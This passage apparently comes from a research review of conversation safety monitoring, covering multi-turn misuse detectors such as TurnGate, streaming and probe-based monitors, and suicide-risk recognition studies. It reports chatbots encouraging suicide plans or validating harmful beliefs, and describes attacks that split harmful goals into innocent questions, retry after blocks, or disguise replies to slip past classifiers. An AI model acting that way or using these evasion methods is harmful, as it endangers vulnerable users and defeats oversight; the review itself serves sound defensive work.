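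In a second letter a month later, Roblox (2026) wrote that it had changed its reporting threshold to cut the "noise" of reports the police could not act on. It had also reviewed old reports with NCMEC and found people marked as victims who looked more like bystanders. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* reports that NCMEC later told the committee that all the companies it had criticised, including Roblox, had significantly improved their reports. After a change in threshold, a fall in the number of reports could reflect better judgement, and counts from before and after are hard to compare.

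In August, *Roblox vows to make changes after Australian regulator found yet more child safety lapses* (Moon, 2026) reported the regulator's finding that adults could still contact children on Roblox after years of promises to prevent it. In November, survivors told the Senate subcommittee how predators groom children on the platform, according to *Survivors of sexual abuse told lawmakers about their experiences on Roblox* (Chatterjee, 2026). Such testimony establishes that some grooming gets past the platform's safeguards, but not how often, or whether Sentinel had already flagged the offenders.

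Some of the information Hawley and Durbin demanded from Roblox would help answer that. They asked what share of reported accounts a human investigated and what share the company then banned. They also asked for documents on whether Roblox applies its grooming detection to chat functions that outside developers build into their games. If it does not, Sentinel would miss offenders who use those functions.

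## Detecting misuse spread over several turns with an AI assistant

Unlike a monitor on a chat platform, a monitor on an AI assistant can prevent some harm by withholding the assistant's reply. But a user with a harmful goal doesn't have to state it.

### Why filters that judge one message fail

A filter that checks one message at a time has to allow questions that many harmless people ask, such as how a chemical reaction works or how intruders get into a network. A harmful project split into such questions therefore gets through, and a stricter filter would mostly block chemistry students and network administrators.

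Companies also train assistants to refuse harmful requests, and this training has the same weakness. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* tested assistants on 132 harmful goals, with a simulated user either stating the whole goal in one request or working towards it over a conversation. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 10% of the single requests and in 86% of the conversations. The figures were 1% and 42% for Qwen3-4B, and 0% and 14% for GPT-5-mini. Part of the increase may be because a conversation gives an assistant several chances to say something harmful.

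The obvious way to detect misuse spread over several turns is to judge the whole conversation. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) recommends this for AI-generated picture stories, in which images that look harmless separately can tell a hateful story together. Its monitor reads all of the user's inputs in order before the system generates the next picture. The monitor had high recall and few false alarms.

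But seeing the full conversation doesn't guarantee that a monitor will detect misuse. Llama Guard 3 missed 99.8% of the harmful conversations in the test by Shen and colleagues, although it had the full conversation and the draft reply at every turn. Llama Guard sorts text into hazard categories, and a conversation can supply everything a harmful project needs without any passage that clearly fits one.

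### How TurnGate learns when to block

TurnGate, which Shen and colleagues released in May 2026, is trained specifically to detect misuse spread over several turns. Its training data was built from 400 harmful and 400 benign goals, divided equally between chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated user pursued each goal in 20 separate conversations with an assistant, which produced 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign dialogues.

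The benign dialogues are hard negatives, meaning the researchers chose them because they look like harmful ones. Their goals come from the same public collection as the harmful goals and share much of their technical vocabulary. A monitor that reacted only to words like "phishing" would therefore flag both.

Each harmful dialogue ends at its closure turn, where the reply would first give the user enough to do harm. During training, the result of passing or blocking a draft reply depends on the turn:

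| Turn | Pass | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Before the closure turn | Reward for leaving the user alone | Penalty for blocking too early |
| At the closure turn | Penalty for a miss | Reward for blocking on time |
| Any turn of a benign dialogue | Reward for leaving the user alone | Penalty for a false alarm |

The penalty for blocking too early shrinks as the block gets closer to the closure turn. In training, TurnGate first learns to copy the correct choice at each turn, with more weight on the choices that have the largest rewards or penalties. Reinforcement learning on recorded conversations then adjusts it to account for how each choice affects later turns.

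The sizes of the penalties determine how cautious the monitor becomes. Suppose it estimates a 30% chance that the draft completes a harmful project, a 50% chance that the user is harmful but doesn't have enough yet, and a 20% chance that the user is benign. Suppose also that a false alarm costs 1 and an early block costs 0.5. Counting only the penalties, blocking has an expected cost of

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.45

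If a miss has a loss of 1, passing has an expected loss of 0.30 and is the better choice. If a miss has a loss of 3, the expected loss from passing rises to 0.90 and the monitor should block, even though the estimated chance that the block is early or mistaken is 70%.

### How often TurnGate blocks at the right turn

Shen and colleagues tested TurnGate on goals that were not in its training data. The table compares TurnGate with monitors that were not trained on this data, including three prompts for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

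| Monitor | Reads the draft reply | On time | Too early | Missed | Benign dialogues untouched |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TurnGate | Yes | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 83.4% |
| Sequential Monitor, GPT-5.2 | No | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| Intention Analysis, GPT-5.2 | No | 20.3% | 17.4% | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| Simple harm prompt, GPT-5.2 | Yes | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | Yes | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% | 86.3% |
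| Llama Guard 3 | Yes | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

TurnGate's lead is large, but its exact percentages are less certain than you would expect from a test set of about 1,200 harmful and 1,200 benign dialogues, because those dialogues come from only 60 harmful and 60 benign goals. If TurnGate treated all 20 dialogues about a goal alike, the margin of error on its 83.4% for benign dialogues would be about nine percentage points. The true margin is probably smaller, because dialogues about the same goal differ.

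### What the early blocks mean

Even the best monitor in this test stopped almost as many harmful conversations too early as on time. The published averages imply that the early blocks came about two turns before the closure turn, less than halfway through the conversation. A typical early block would come at turn 2 of a conversation that became dangerous at turn 4.

Reinforcement learning cut misses by 20 percentage points, but early blocks rose by 13 points and on-time blocks by only 7. About two thirds of the improvement in misses therefore came from blocking more conversations too early.

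TurnGate blocked 40.9% of harmful dialogues before their closure turn but only 16.6% of benign dialogues at any turn, so something in the early turns distinguishes the two. That difference could be real evidence of intent or a pattern in how the automated user pursued the harmful goals. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that TurnGate may have learned regularities of their simulated attacks.

Half of TurnGate's blocks on harmful dialogues came when the reply was still safe to deliver, so a company can't treat a block as a sign that the next reply would have been dangerous. Blocking too early is a mild error if the company wants to stop attackers, since an attacker loses a couple of harmless answers. But a user blocked at that point might have turned out to be benign.

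The false-alarm rate of 16.6% would be lower in ordinary traffic, because most people don't ask an assistant about subjects that resemble chemical weapons or hacking. If 1 in 50 benign conversations resembled the hard negatives, and TurnGate never flagged the rest, it would flag about 0.33% of benign conversations, or 33 in every 10,000. Even then, if only one in 10,000 conversations were harmful, about 2% of the alarms would be correct.

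Companies can measure the rate on their own traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's latest classifiers flagged 0.05% of real traffic to its Claude assistant, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. These classifiers look only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The gap between 0.05% and 16.6% mainly reflects differences between the conversations in each test, so it is weak evidence of which monitor is better.

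### Whether reading the draft reply helps

Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor should read the assistant's draft reply as well as the user's messages, because otherwise it has to predict how the assistant will answer. The Sequential Monitor, which does not read the draft, wrongly blocked 35.2% of benign dialogues, about twice as many as TurnGate.

The argument is sound, but the table doesn't show how much the draft contributes. With GPT-5.2 as the model, the simple prompt that included the draft missed 78.7% of harmful dialogues, while the Sequential Monitor missed 41.2% without it. The two prompts also set different tasks. With the Sequential Monitor's prompt, the model judges whether the user's messages together suggest a malicious aim, while with the simple prompt it judges whether the current exchange produces harmful content. TurnGate differs from both in its training. A cleaner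 test would be to train TurnGate once with the drafts and once without.

The harm-amplification study comes closer, since it ran the same filters with and without the newest reply. In this study, a flag added a warning to the assistant's instructions but did not block anything, so some harmful answers still got through. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-oss-safeguard.

| Assistant | Harmful conversations, without reply | Harmful conversations, with reply | Benign conversations refused, without reply | Benign conversations refused, with reply |
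|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6% | 37.1% | 55.5% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.4% | 19.7% | 62.3% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 11.4% | 53.4% | 17.1% |

When GPT-oss-safeguard also read the assistant's reply, needless refusals fell greatly but more harm got through. The reply seems to have served mostly as evidence that a suspicious question had received a safe answer. The effect depends on the filter, since with Llama Guard 3, somewhat fewer conversations ended in harm when it read the reply.

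The study's own monitor, TrajSafe, reads the conversation up to the user's latest message and gives the assistant instructions on how to respond, without seeing the draft reply. With TrajSafe, the share of harmful conversations fell to 9.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.8% for the other two assistants, and needless refusals rose by less than three percentage points for each. Inspecting a reply afterwards is less necessary when the monitor can influence it, though TrajSafe was trained on scenarios much like those in the test.

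Red-teaming at Anthropic gives some evidence for checking the question and the reply together. Attackers had got the assistant to reply in disguised terms that looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the reply. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that checks the reply in context as the assistant writes it. Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old system over 695,000 queries and two in the new one over 226,000, about half the rate.

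Red-teamers found only two weaknesses in 226,000 queries, but this could easily be luck, since the old rate would have produced about four. In a version that used less compute and also read both sides of the conversation, they found five weaknesses in 569,000 queries, compared with about 11 at the old rate. Luck is a less likely explanation for that result, although the red-teamers worked on different questions and under a different payment scheme.

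### New subjects and persistent attackers

TurnGate does considerably worse on subjects outside its training data. Shen and colleagues trained separate versions on chemistry and cybersecurity, then tested each version on both subjects.

| Trained on | Tested on | On time | Too early | Missed | Benign dialogues untouched |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 39.9% | 39.3% | 20.8% | 92.9% |
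| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 26.9% | 22.8% | 50.3% | 86.3% |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 42.0% | 46.3% | 11.8% | 97.4% |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 32.8% | 26.0% | 41.2% | 73.9% |

On a new subject, the monitor missed two to four times as many harmful dialogues and raised more false alarms. It still had a better overall score than the untrained monitors in the same test. Both single-subject versions left more benign dialogues untouched on their own subject (92.9% and 97.4%) than the main version did across the two (83.4%). The reason is unclear, but the result suggests that training on more subjects doesn't automatically make the monitor more precise.

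Shen and colleagues also tested TurnGate on harmful goals from other public collections, where it reduced the attacker's success in 10 of 12 categories. In *TurnGate*, a summary of the project, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that the largest reductions were up to 45% for illegal goods and 40% for physical harm. Malware and hacking was one of the two categories that did not improve, even though half the training data was about cybersecurity. TurnGate also gave some protection to a different assistant, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and against a different automated attacker, although the improvement was smaller against that attacker.

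The main test used only dialogues recorded in advance, so the attacker could not respond to a block. In a live test, the attacker could try another line of questioning whenever TurnGate stopped it. The attacker achieved 26% of the harmful goals after one round of five attempts and just under 68% after five rounds, compared with about 77% against Intention Analysis. Qwen3Guard did little better than no monitor.

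Persistence alone could explain this increase. If the attacker had a 26% chance in every round, its chance of succeeding at least once in five rounds would be

1 − 0.74⁵ ≈ 78%

The observed figure is lower, probably because some goals were harder than others. The result therefore gives no sign that the attacker learned how to defeat TurnGate. The attacker could succeed just by trying again, because TurnGate judges each conversation without counting the user's earlier failures. A company could treat several blocks on the same account as further evidence of harmful intent, which would make repeated attempts riskier for the attacker.

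### Stopping a reply partway through

Assistants usually display a reply while they are still writing it. A monitor that waits for the complete reply makes the user wait too, and one that checks the reply after the user has seen it is too late. A monitor can instead check the reply token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), rather than turn by turn, and stop it when it becomes harmful.

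Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built the Streaming Content Monitor to judge replies before they are complete. In *From Judgment to Interference*, they argue that classifiers trained on complete replies are poorly suited to this because they never learned to judge partial ones. Their dataset, FineHarm, labels individual words in about 29,000 replies. They had a language model mark each sentence as harmful or harmless, then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in the harmful sentences as harmful and all other words as harmless. This method is crude, since an innocent noun in a harmful sentence counts as harmful, but it worked better than two more elaborate ones they tried.

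The monitor scores each new token between 0 and 1 and stops the reply once k tokens have scored above a threshold. The largest version used a k of 4 and a threshold of 0.7. Raising k reduces false alarms but increases misses. When Li and colleagues raised k from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

During training, a second scorer judges the complete reply, and the monitor receives a penalty if the two disagree:

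penalty = −ln(1 − R + R × T)

Here R is the score for the whole reply and T is the highest score of any token in it. If R is 0.9 and T is only 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If T is also 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. This trains the monitor to flag at least one token in every harmful reply. The second scorer is used only during training.

The results below are for models with seven billion parameters.

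| Monitor | Harmful replies caught | Benign replies flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained on complete replies, reads the complete reply | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Trained on complete replies, reads along | 98.4% | 36.8% |
| Streaming Content Monitor, reads along | 97.2% | 2.3% |

On average, the Streaming Content Monitor read the first 18% of a harmful reply before stopping it. It stopped about half of harmful replies within the first 10% and over 80% within the first 30%. Harmful replies in the FineHarm dataset average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. Some harmful text will usually be on the screen by then, because the monitor acts only after it flags four suspicious tokens.

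The test is also easier than it looks, because nearly 99% of the harmful replies in FineHarm answer an openly harmful prompt. Flagging every answer to such a prompt, whatever the answer said, would catch those 99% but also flag 37% of the benign replies. The monitor in the second row had almost exactly these results, though the match may be a coincidence. The Streaming Content Monitor's real advantage is that it can recognise a safe answer to a harmful prompt. When a user splits a goal into innocent-looking questions, no prompt is openly harmful, and each reply may look as harmless as the question.

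### Reading the model's internal state

A separate monitor needs its own computing power to read the text, while a probe is a much smaller classifier that reuses the assistant's calculations. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states, which represent what it has read so far. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a risk score.

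In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. The probes ran in less than a millisecond and had F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three datasets. For the test that produced the 99% score, the researchers left out disguised prompts and used only those that were plainly harmful or plainly benign. None of the tests measured how a goal emerges over several turns.

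Google DeepMind uses probes on its Gemini assistant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Averaging over the whole text can dilute a short harmful passage, so some of their designs use the highest-scoring tokens or the highest-scoring short stretch instead.

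The researchers also combined the probe with a larger language model. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the larger model. The combination used Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 8% of cases and had a lower error rate than either part alone, although the margins of error were wide. Multi-turn conversations remained a weakness, and the probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

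Probes can overreact to single words. A biologist and a would-be poisoner may name the same toxin, and that one high-scoring token can be enough to flag the biologist. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by averaging the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens during training and penalising uneven scores in benign conversations. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 35.6% more harmful exchanges than a strong earlier design.

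These windows overlap, like those in Vogt and colleagues' grooming detector, so a single striking word can still raise all eight scores. The penalty for uneven scores is therefore important.

### Predicting harmful text before it appears

*AERIC* (2026) describes a probe that tries to raise the alarm before the assistant writes anything harmful. It computes three scores from the hidden state at each token:

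- hazard, which is high if harmful text is likely to begin within the next 16 tokens
- support, which is high if the reply looks safe, supportive or calming
- drift, which is high if the reply is moving away from the prompt in the direction that unsafe answers usually take

The combined score is

gₜ = hazard − α × support + β × drift

where α and β are fixed weights. To prevent one odd token from triggering an alarm, AERIC smooths the score over time:

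mₜ = 0.3 × gₜ + 0.7 × mₜ₋₁

The monitor raises an alarm when mₜ reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on FineHarm replies so that no more than 10% of the safe ones would trigger an alarm. With Qwen3-8B as the assistant, the monitor then flagged 90% of the harmful FineHarm replies within 16 tokens. Lowering the false-alarm limit to 5% reduced that share to 77%.

In the next test, the assistants received harmful requests from two collections, HarmBench and SocialHarmBench, with instructions not to refuse. The table shows the share of replies AERIC had flagged after a given number of tokens.

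| Requests | Assistant | 8 tokens | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench | Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 64.4% |
| HarmBench | Gemma 4 | 34.4% | 35.9% | 40.6% | 46.6% |
| SocialHarmBench | Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 64.4% | 65.9% | 68.5% |
| SocialHarmBench | Gemma 4 | 67.6% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 73.6% |

AERIC had raised no alarm after 64 tokens for between a quarter and just over half of the replies. When it did raise one, it usually did so within the first eight tokens. Since the hidden state also represents the prompt, many of these alarms may have been responses to an openly harmful request rather than predictions of what the assistant was about to write. Every request in this test was harmful, so the test cannot measure the false-alarm rate.

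A streaming version of Qwen3Guard flagged only 7% to 33% of the same replies by token 64. Qwen3Guard used its built-in alarm setting, while AERIC's threshold allowed false alarms on up to 10% of safe calibration replies, so part of AERIC's lead may come from raising alarms more readily. AERIC's speed advantage is clearer, because it added 2.3% to the time taken to generate a reply, compared with 79% for Qwen3Guard.

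AERIC was less reliable when the harm was implicit, as in bad advice delivered in a friendly tone. With Qwen3-8B, its AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.86 on a set of harmful advice and 0.71 on a set of unsafe dialogue. On the advice, the hazard score alone reached only 0.69. Adding the support score raised this to 0.84, so most of the improvement came from recognising safe replies. These figures use the score at the end of each reply, so they don't measure how far ahead AERIC can predict harm.

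## Recognising self-harm risk in conversations with AI assistants

Refusing a dangerous request can be enough to stop misuse, but a user at risk of self-harm is still in danger after a refusal and may also feel rejected. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) therefore objects to safety tests that mainly count refusals. It argues that a good reply recognises the crisis, calms it and connects the user to human help.

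The risk can also rise and fall. A user may mention suicidal thoughts, feel calmer after ten minutes of talking, and then ask a question that suggests a plan. A monitor that stopped reading after its first alarm would miss the change. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach in Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support. When a separate classifier confirms a risk, the app displays crisis resources and keeps monitoring as the conversation continues, checking Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

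### Recognising distress instead of predicting suicide

A safety monitor should not try to predict who will die by suicide, because even clinicians who meet their patients in person cannot do so reliably. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a British inquiry into 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the final contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk, even though many had known risk factors such as earlier self-harm. The figure covers only people who died, so it doesn't show how staff rated the far larger number who survived, and a low rating may still mean a lower risk than a high one.

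Suicide is hard to predict partly because its risk factors are common and suicide itself is rare. Suppose a test catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If it is used to detect suicidal thoughts, and these are present in 1 conversation in 100, about 45% of its alarms are correct. If it is used to predict death by suicide in the coming month, and 1 user in 100,000 will die, only about 1 alarm in 1,250 is correct. These numbers are invented, and using the same error rates for both tasks makes prediction look more accurate than it is. A death next month also depends on events that haven't happened yet, so no transcript contains all the evidence.

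Present distress is easier to recognise than future risk because the evidence is in the conversation. A clinician can check an alarm against the transcript, and the assistant can ask the user directly. Responding doesn't require a forecast either. Guidance from an expert group convened by the American Association of Suicidology, described by Peart and colleagues, recommends immediate help when someone threatens suicide, looks for a way to do it, or talks or writes about death, and contact with a mental health professional for hopelessness, withdrawal and changes in sleep or mood.

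Recognising risk is still hard when the user only hints at it. In another study that Peart and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 52% of implicit ones. A review of earlier research, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, found that chatbots did adequately when the risk was very low or very high but failed at the levels in between. In one study it covers, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, however acute the risk.

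### How many turns pass before an assistant acts

In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the delay directly. They wrote 12 scripts of five user messages each. In eight, the user starts with vague distress, gives the first meaningful sign of suicide risk at turn 3, is clearly at risk or possibly unsafe at turn 4, and is in acute danger at turn 5. In the other four, the user becomes very distressed but is never suicidal. For each script, three experts, including a psychiatrist, set the latest acceptable turn for directing the user to real-world help.

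In the summer of 2026, the researchers gave the scripts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, an assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance. They entered the messages in three ways: in an ordinary conversation, each in a new conversation, or with all the messages so far in a single prompt. Two raters with mental health training judged the replies without knowing which assistant had written them, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

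The middle columns show how many of the 24 at-risk conversations had received an appropriate intervention by each turn. The last column shows how often a reply to a non-suicidal user wrongly identified a possible risk of suicide or self-harm.

| How the assistant received the messages | By turn 3 | By turn 4 | By turn 5 | Non-suicidal distress misread |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each in a new conversation | 4% | 38% | 63% | 12% |
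| All in a single prompt | 46% | 88% | 88% | 22% |
| In an ordinary conversation | 4% | 42% | 54% | 18% |

In ordinary conversations, the assistants usually first intervened appropriately at turn 4, one turn after the first meaningful sign. In 11 of the 24 conversations, they never did. They often noticed the risk without acting on it, since 71% of their replies from turn 3 onwards explicitly recognised it. In 12 of 96 turn-to-turn steps, the reply became less urgent although the risk had risen.

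Combining the messages into a single prompt helped a great deal, but the prompt also included an instruction to consider all of them, which may explain part of the improvement. The effect also varied between assistants. When the messages came one by one, Doubao intervened in time in seven fewer of its eight at-risk conversations, while ChatGPT did so in one more. A separate monitor could collect the user's messages into a new prompt after every turn, even if the assistant receives them one by one.

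The 18% in the last column is a share of replies, and the share of users affected could be much higher. The 11 mistaken replies came from 12 conversations with non-suicidal users, so between three and 11 of those conversations contained at least one. Six replies recommended immediate crisis or emergency help. Four scripts with non-suicidal users are too few for a reliable rate, but a test without any could not distinguish an assistant that recognises suicide risk from one that treats every sad user as suicidal. Two other evaluations with conversations of up to 20 turns, *K-Bench* (2026) and *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), also include simulated users who are not at risk.

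### Small signs in an everyday conversation

The scripts by Liu and colleagues end in an emergency, whereas the user in the tests by Peart and colleagues never states an intention to die. Over 21 turns, the user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend or making dinner from an egg and some pasta, and makes five remarks that suggest something is wrong. In the depression version, the remarks concern poor sleep, poor appetite, low motivation, trouble concentrating and withdrawal from other people. Other versions concern psychosis and domestic abuse. The remarks come either together at turn 21 or one at a time at turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21.

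Two mental health support workers decided how firmly an assistant should respond to each version, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside. Spreading out the remarks considerably changed the models' replies but hardly changed how the workers expected an assistant to respond.

| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out | Suggested any support, remarks spread out |
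|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 suggested support in 71% of the conversations, but usually less firmly than the support workers wanted, so its 3% figure does not mean that it overlooked the distress in the other 97%. Grok had a more basic problem, as it did not acknowledge the distress in 57% of its replies.

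The test may exaggerate the decline, because it scores only the reply at turn 21. When the remarks are spread out, the user's message at that turn contains just one of them. A model that urged the user to see a doctor at turn 16 and didn't repeat the advice would get no credit. For the same reason, the results can't show when a model first noticed the pattern. Another Claude model judged the replies and might have favoured the two Claude models, although one of the researchers agreed closely with its judgements on a sample of 80.

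Peart and colleagues ran the models without system prompts, safety classifiers or memory, so the products people use may do better or worse. They also warn that a model tuned to catch scattered signs might treat a user who mentions a single late night as at risk. Their comparison conversations contained no signs of distress, so the study doesn't measure that kind of mistake.

### Recognising a crisis and handling it badly

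An assistant can recognise a crisis and still not do enough to connect the user to help. Rein and colleagues tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians had written the user's messages. The clinicians also edited the criteria for a good reply to each conversation, and three language models, calibrated against clinicians, judged the replies. In 35% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one step for connecting the user to help. In most of these conversations the model still offered some route to a human being, but in 5.5% it never did.

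The models met 74.2% of the weighted criteria when the user sent one message and 68.5% when the conversation had several turns. This gap is only weak evidence that longer conversations lead to worse replies, because the short and long conversations were different ones and nearly all the long ones had only three user messages. Rein and colleagues could not tell at which turn the replies went wrong, because the clinicians' labels for individual turns were too unreliable. The psychologists who marked the onset of risk in synthetic conversations also had trouble agreeing on the turn.

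*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the public versions of six products, including companion apps, which offer users a friend or partner to talk to. In 960 conversations of 20 turns each, a language model played users who had either suicidal thoughts or a suicide plan. GPT-5.4 judged every turn using definitions reviewed by six experts, but the study doesn't report a comparison of its verdicts with the experts' own.

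GPT-5.5 recognised the risk in 98% of conversations about suicidal thoughts and in every conversation about a plan. Three Character.AI characters did so in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts but only 17% to 28% of those about a plan. The scoring partly explains why the characters recognised the more explicit danger less often. A conversation counted as recognised if the chatbot responded with appropriate seriousness in at least 60% of the risky turns, but not if it missed even one turn about a plan.

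Recognising the risk also did not reliably lead to safe replies. Grok 4.3 recognised it in 85% of its conversations, yet 82.5% of all its conversations contained five or more instances of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs or encouraging a plan. A monitor judged only by whether it notices risk would score well in many conversations where the user received dangerous replies.

### Whether safeguards weaken in long conversations

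In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI explained that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

Language models can also become worse at detecting suicidal thoughts as a conversation gets longer. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, into transcripts of therapy and synthetic conversations, after 0 to 200 earlier turns. They asked 49 language models and eight clinicians whether each statement expressed suicidal thoughts. F1 scores fell in every model family as the number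 of earlier turns increased, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 at both 0 and 200 turns. Even so, eight of the nine proprietary models were more accurate than the clinicians after 200 turns.

The content of the earlier conversation affected the decline, which length alone did not explain. Adversarial material caused the largest drop. Repeating the instructions recovered a median of 89% of the lost performance in therapy conversations, but only 38% in one of the adversarial conditions. A separate monitor can repeat its instructions at every check, but an assistant that has spent hours playing a character or keeping a user company has more context that can interfere with its instructions.

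The companies' own tests show improvement, but the size of the remaining problem is unclear. In a December 2025 post, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 56% of multi-turn scenarios. Its successor, Opus 4.5, scored 98.6% and 86%. The two tests use different situations, and the multi-turn test also measures whether the model asks clarifying questions and avoids being overbearing, so conversation length is only one possible reason for the lower multi-turn scores.

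Anthropic also had its models take over real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of them and Opus 4.1 in 36%, so the newer model was much better at changing course after a conversation had gone wrong.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models maintained more than 95% reliability in difficult long conversations. In May 2026, it reported that further changes had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. A score above 95% can't rise by 50%, so the two tests must have measured different things. The earlier test included users who asked for self-harm instructions, while the later one focused on risk that became clear only over time. OpenAI didn't give a starting score in the later post. If the improvement is relative, the share of safe responses could have risen from 40% to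 60% or from 60% to 90%.

The May update also carried safety information from one conversation to the next, which improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without this information in everyday chats. This is some evidence that the update did not make the model overcautious in general, but a more cautious model is most likely to misread people who are sad, grieving or writing about suicide.

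### A separate classifier on real conversations

Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that displays a banner with helplines when a conversation suggests suicidal thoughts. It also flags fiction about suicide or self-harm, so some novelists will see the banner. The company reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of benign requests on these subjects, but that figure measures the model's answers to single messages, not the classifier's errors. Anthropic's post does not report what share of risky conversations the classifier catches or what share of its alarms are correct, and neither does the OpenAI post that gave the estimate of 0.15% of weekly users.

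Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 real conversations with the chatbot Ash from the autumn and winter of 2025, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. A language model read each finished conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it flagged a conversation that Ash's classifier had not, clinicians read the transcript.

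The clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. The classifier had detected another 456 of the flagged conversations, which the clinicians did not review. Even if all 456 were real, the classifier caught only 85% of known cases (456 of 536). Ash, the model talking to the user, provided crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases. In one conversation, a user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash understood it but the classifier did not react. The main argument for having both systems is that they failed in different places.

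The audit also produced false alarms. In September, a conversation went to the clinicians if any of its four readings flagged it, and they found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 231 of the 276 conversations they read. Reading that many was more work than they could sustain, so the December audit required three flags. The clinicians then found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 33 of 68 conversations.

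Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations to check for cases that every automated system had missed. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues calculate that failures affect at most 0.5% of all conversations, at 95% confidence. But only 1% of the sample contained any risk, so Ash could fail in about half of the conversations that contain risk and still be within that limit, and six cases are too few to rule this out.

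On this sample, the auditing model found all six cases and raised five false alarms, for a precision of 55%. Ash's users come for mental health support, and the share at risk would be lower among users of a general assistant. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were risky and the error rates stayed the same, about 11% of the alarms would be correct. The audit also can't show how early any system could have raised an alarm, because the model and the clinicians both read conversations that had already ended.

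### What the lawsuits allege

Several families have sued over deaths they blame on AI assistants. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI for wrongful death. A Canadian mother sued in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) described her suit as the latest of several accusing OpenAI of failing to address dangerous conversations. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old, and accused OpenAI of negligence.

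These are allegations. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it trains its models to direct people to professional help such as crisis helplines, and that in rare cases a model may not behave as intended. It was describing its safeguards in general, not responding to any of these cases. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle suits over teenagers' suicides, according to Peart and colleagues. A settlement usually does not establish what a company's systems had detected or when.

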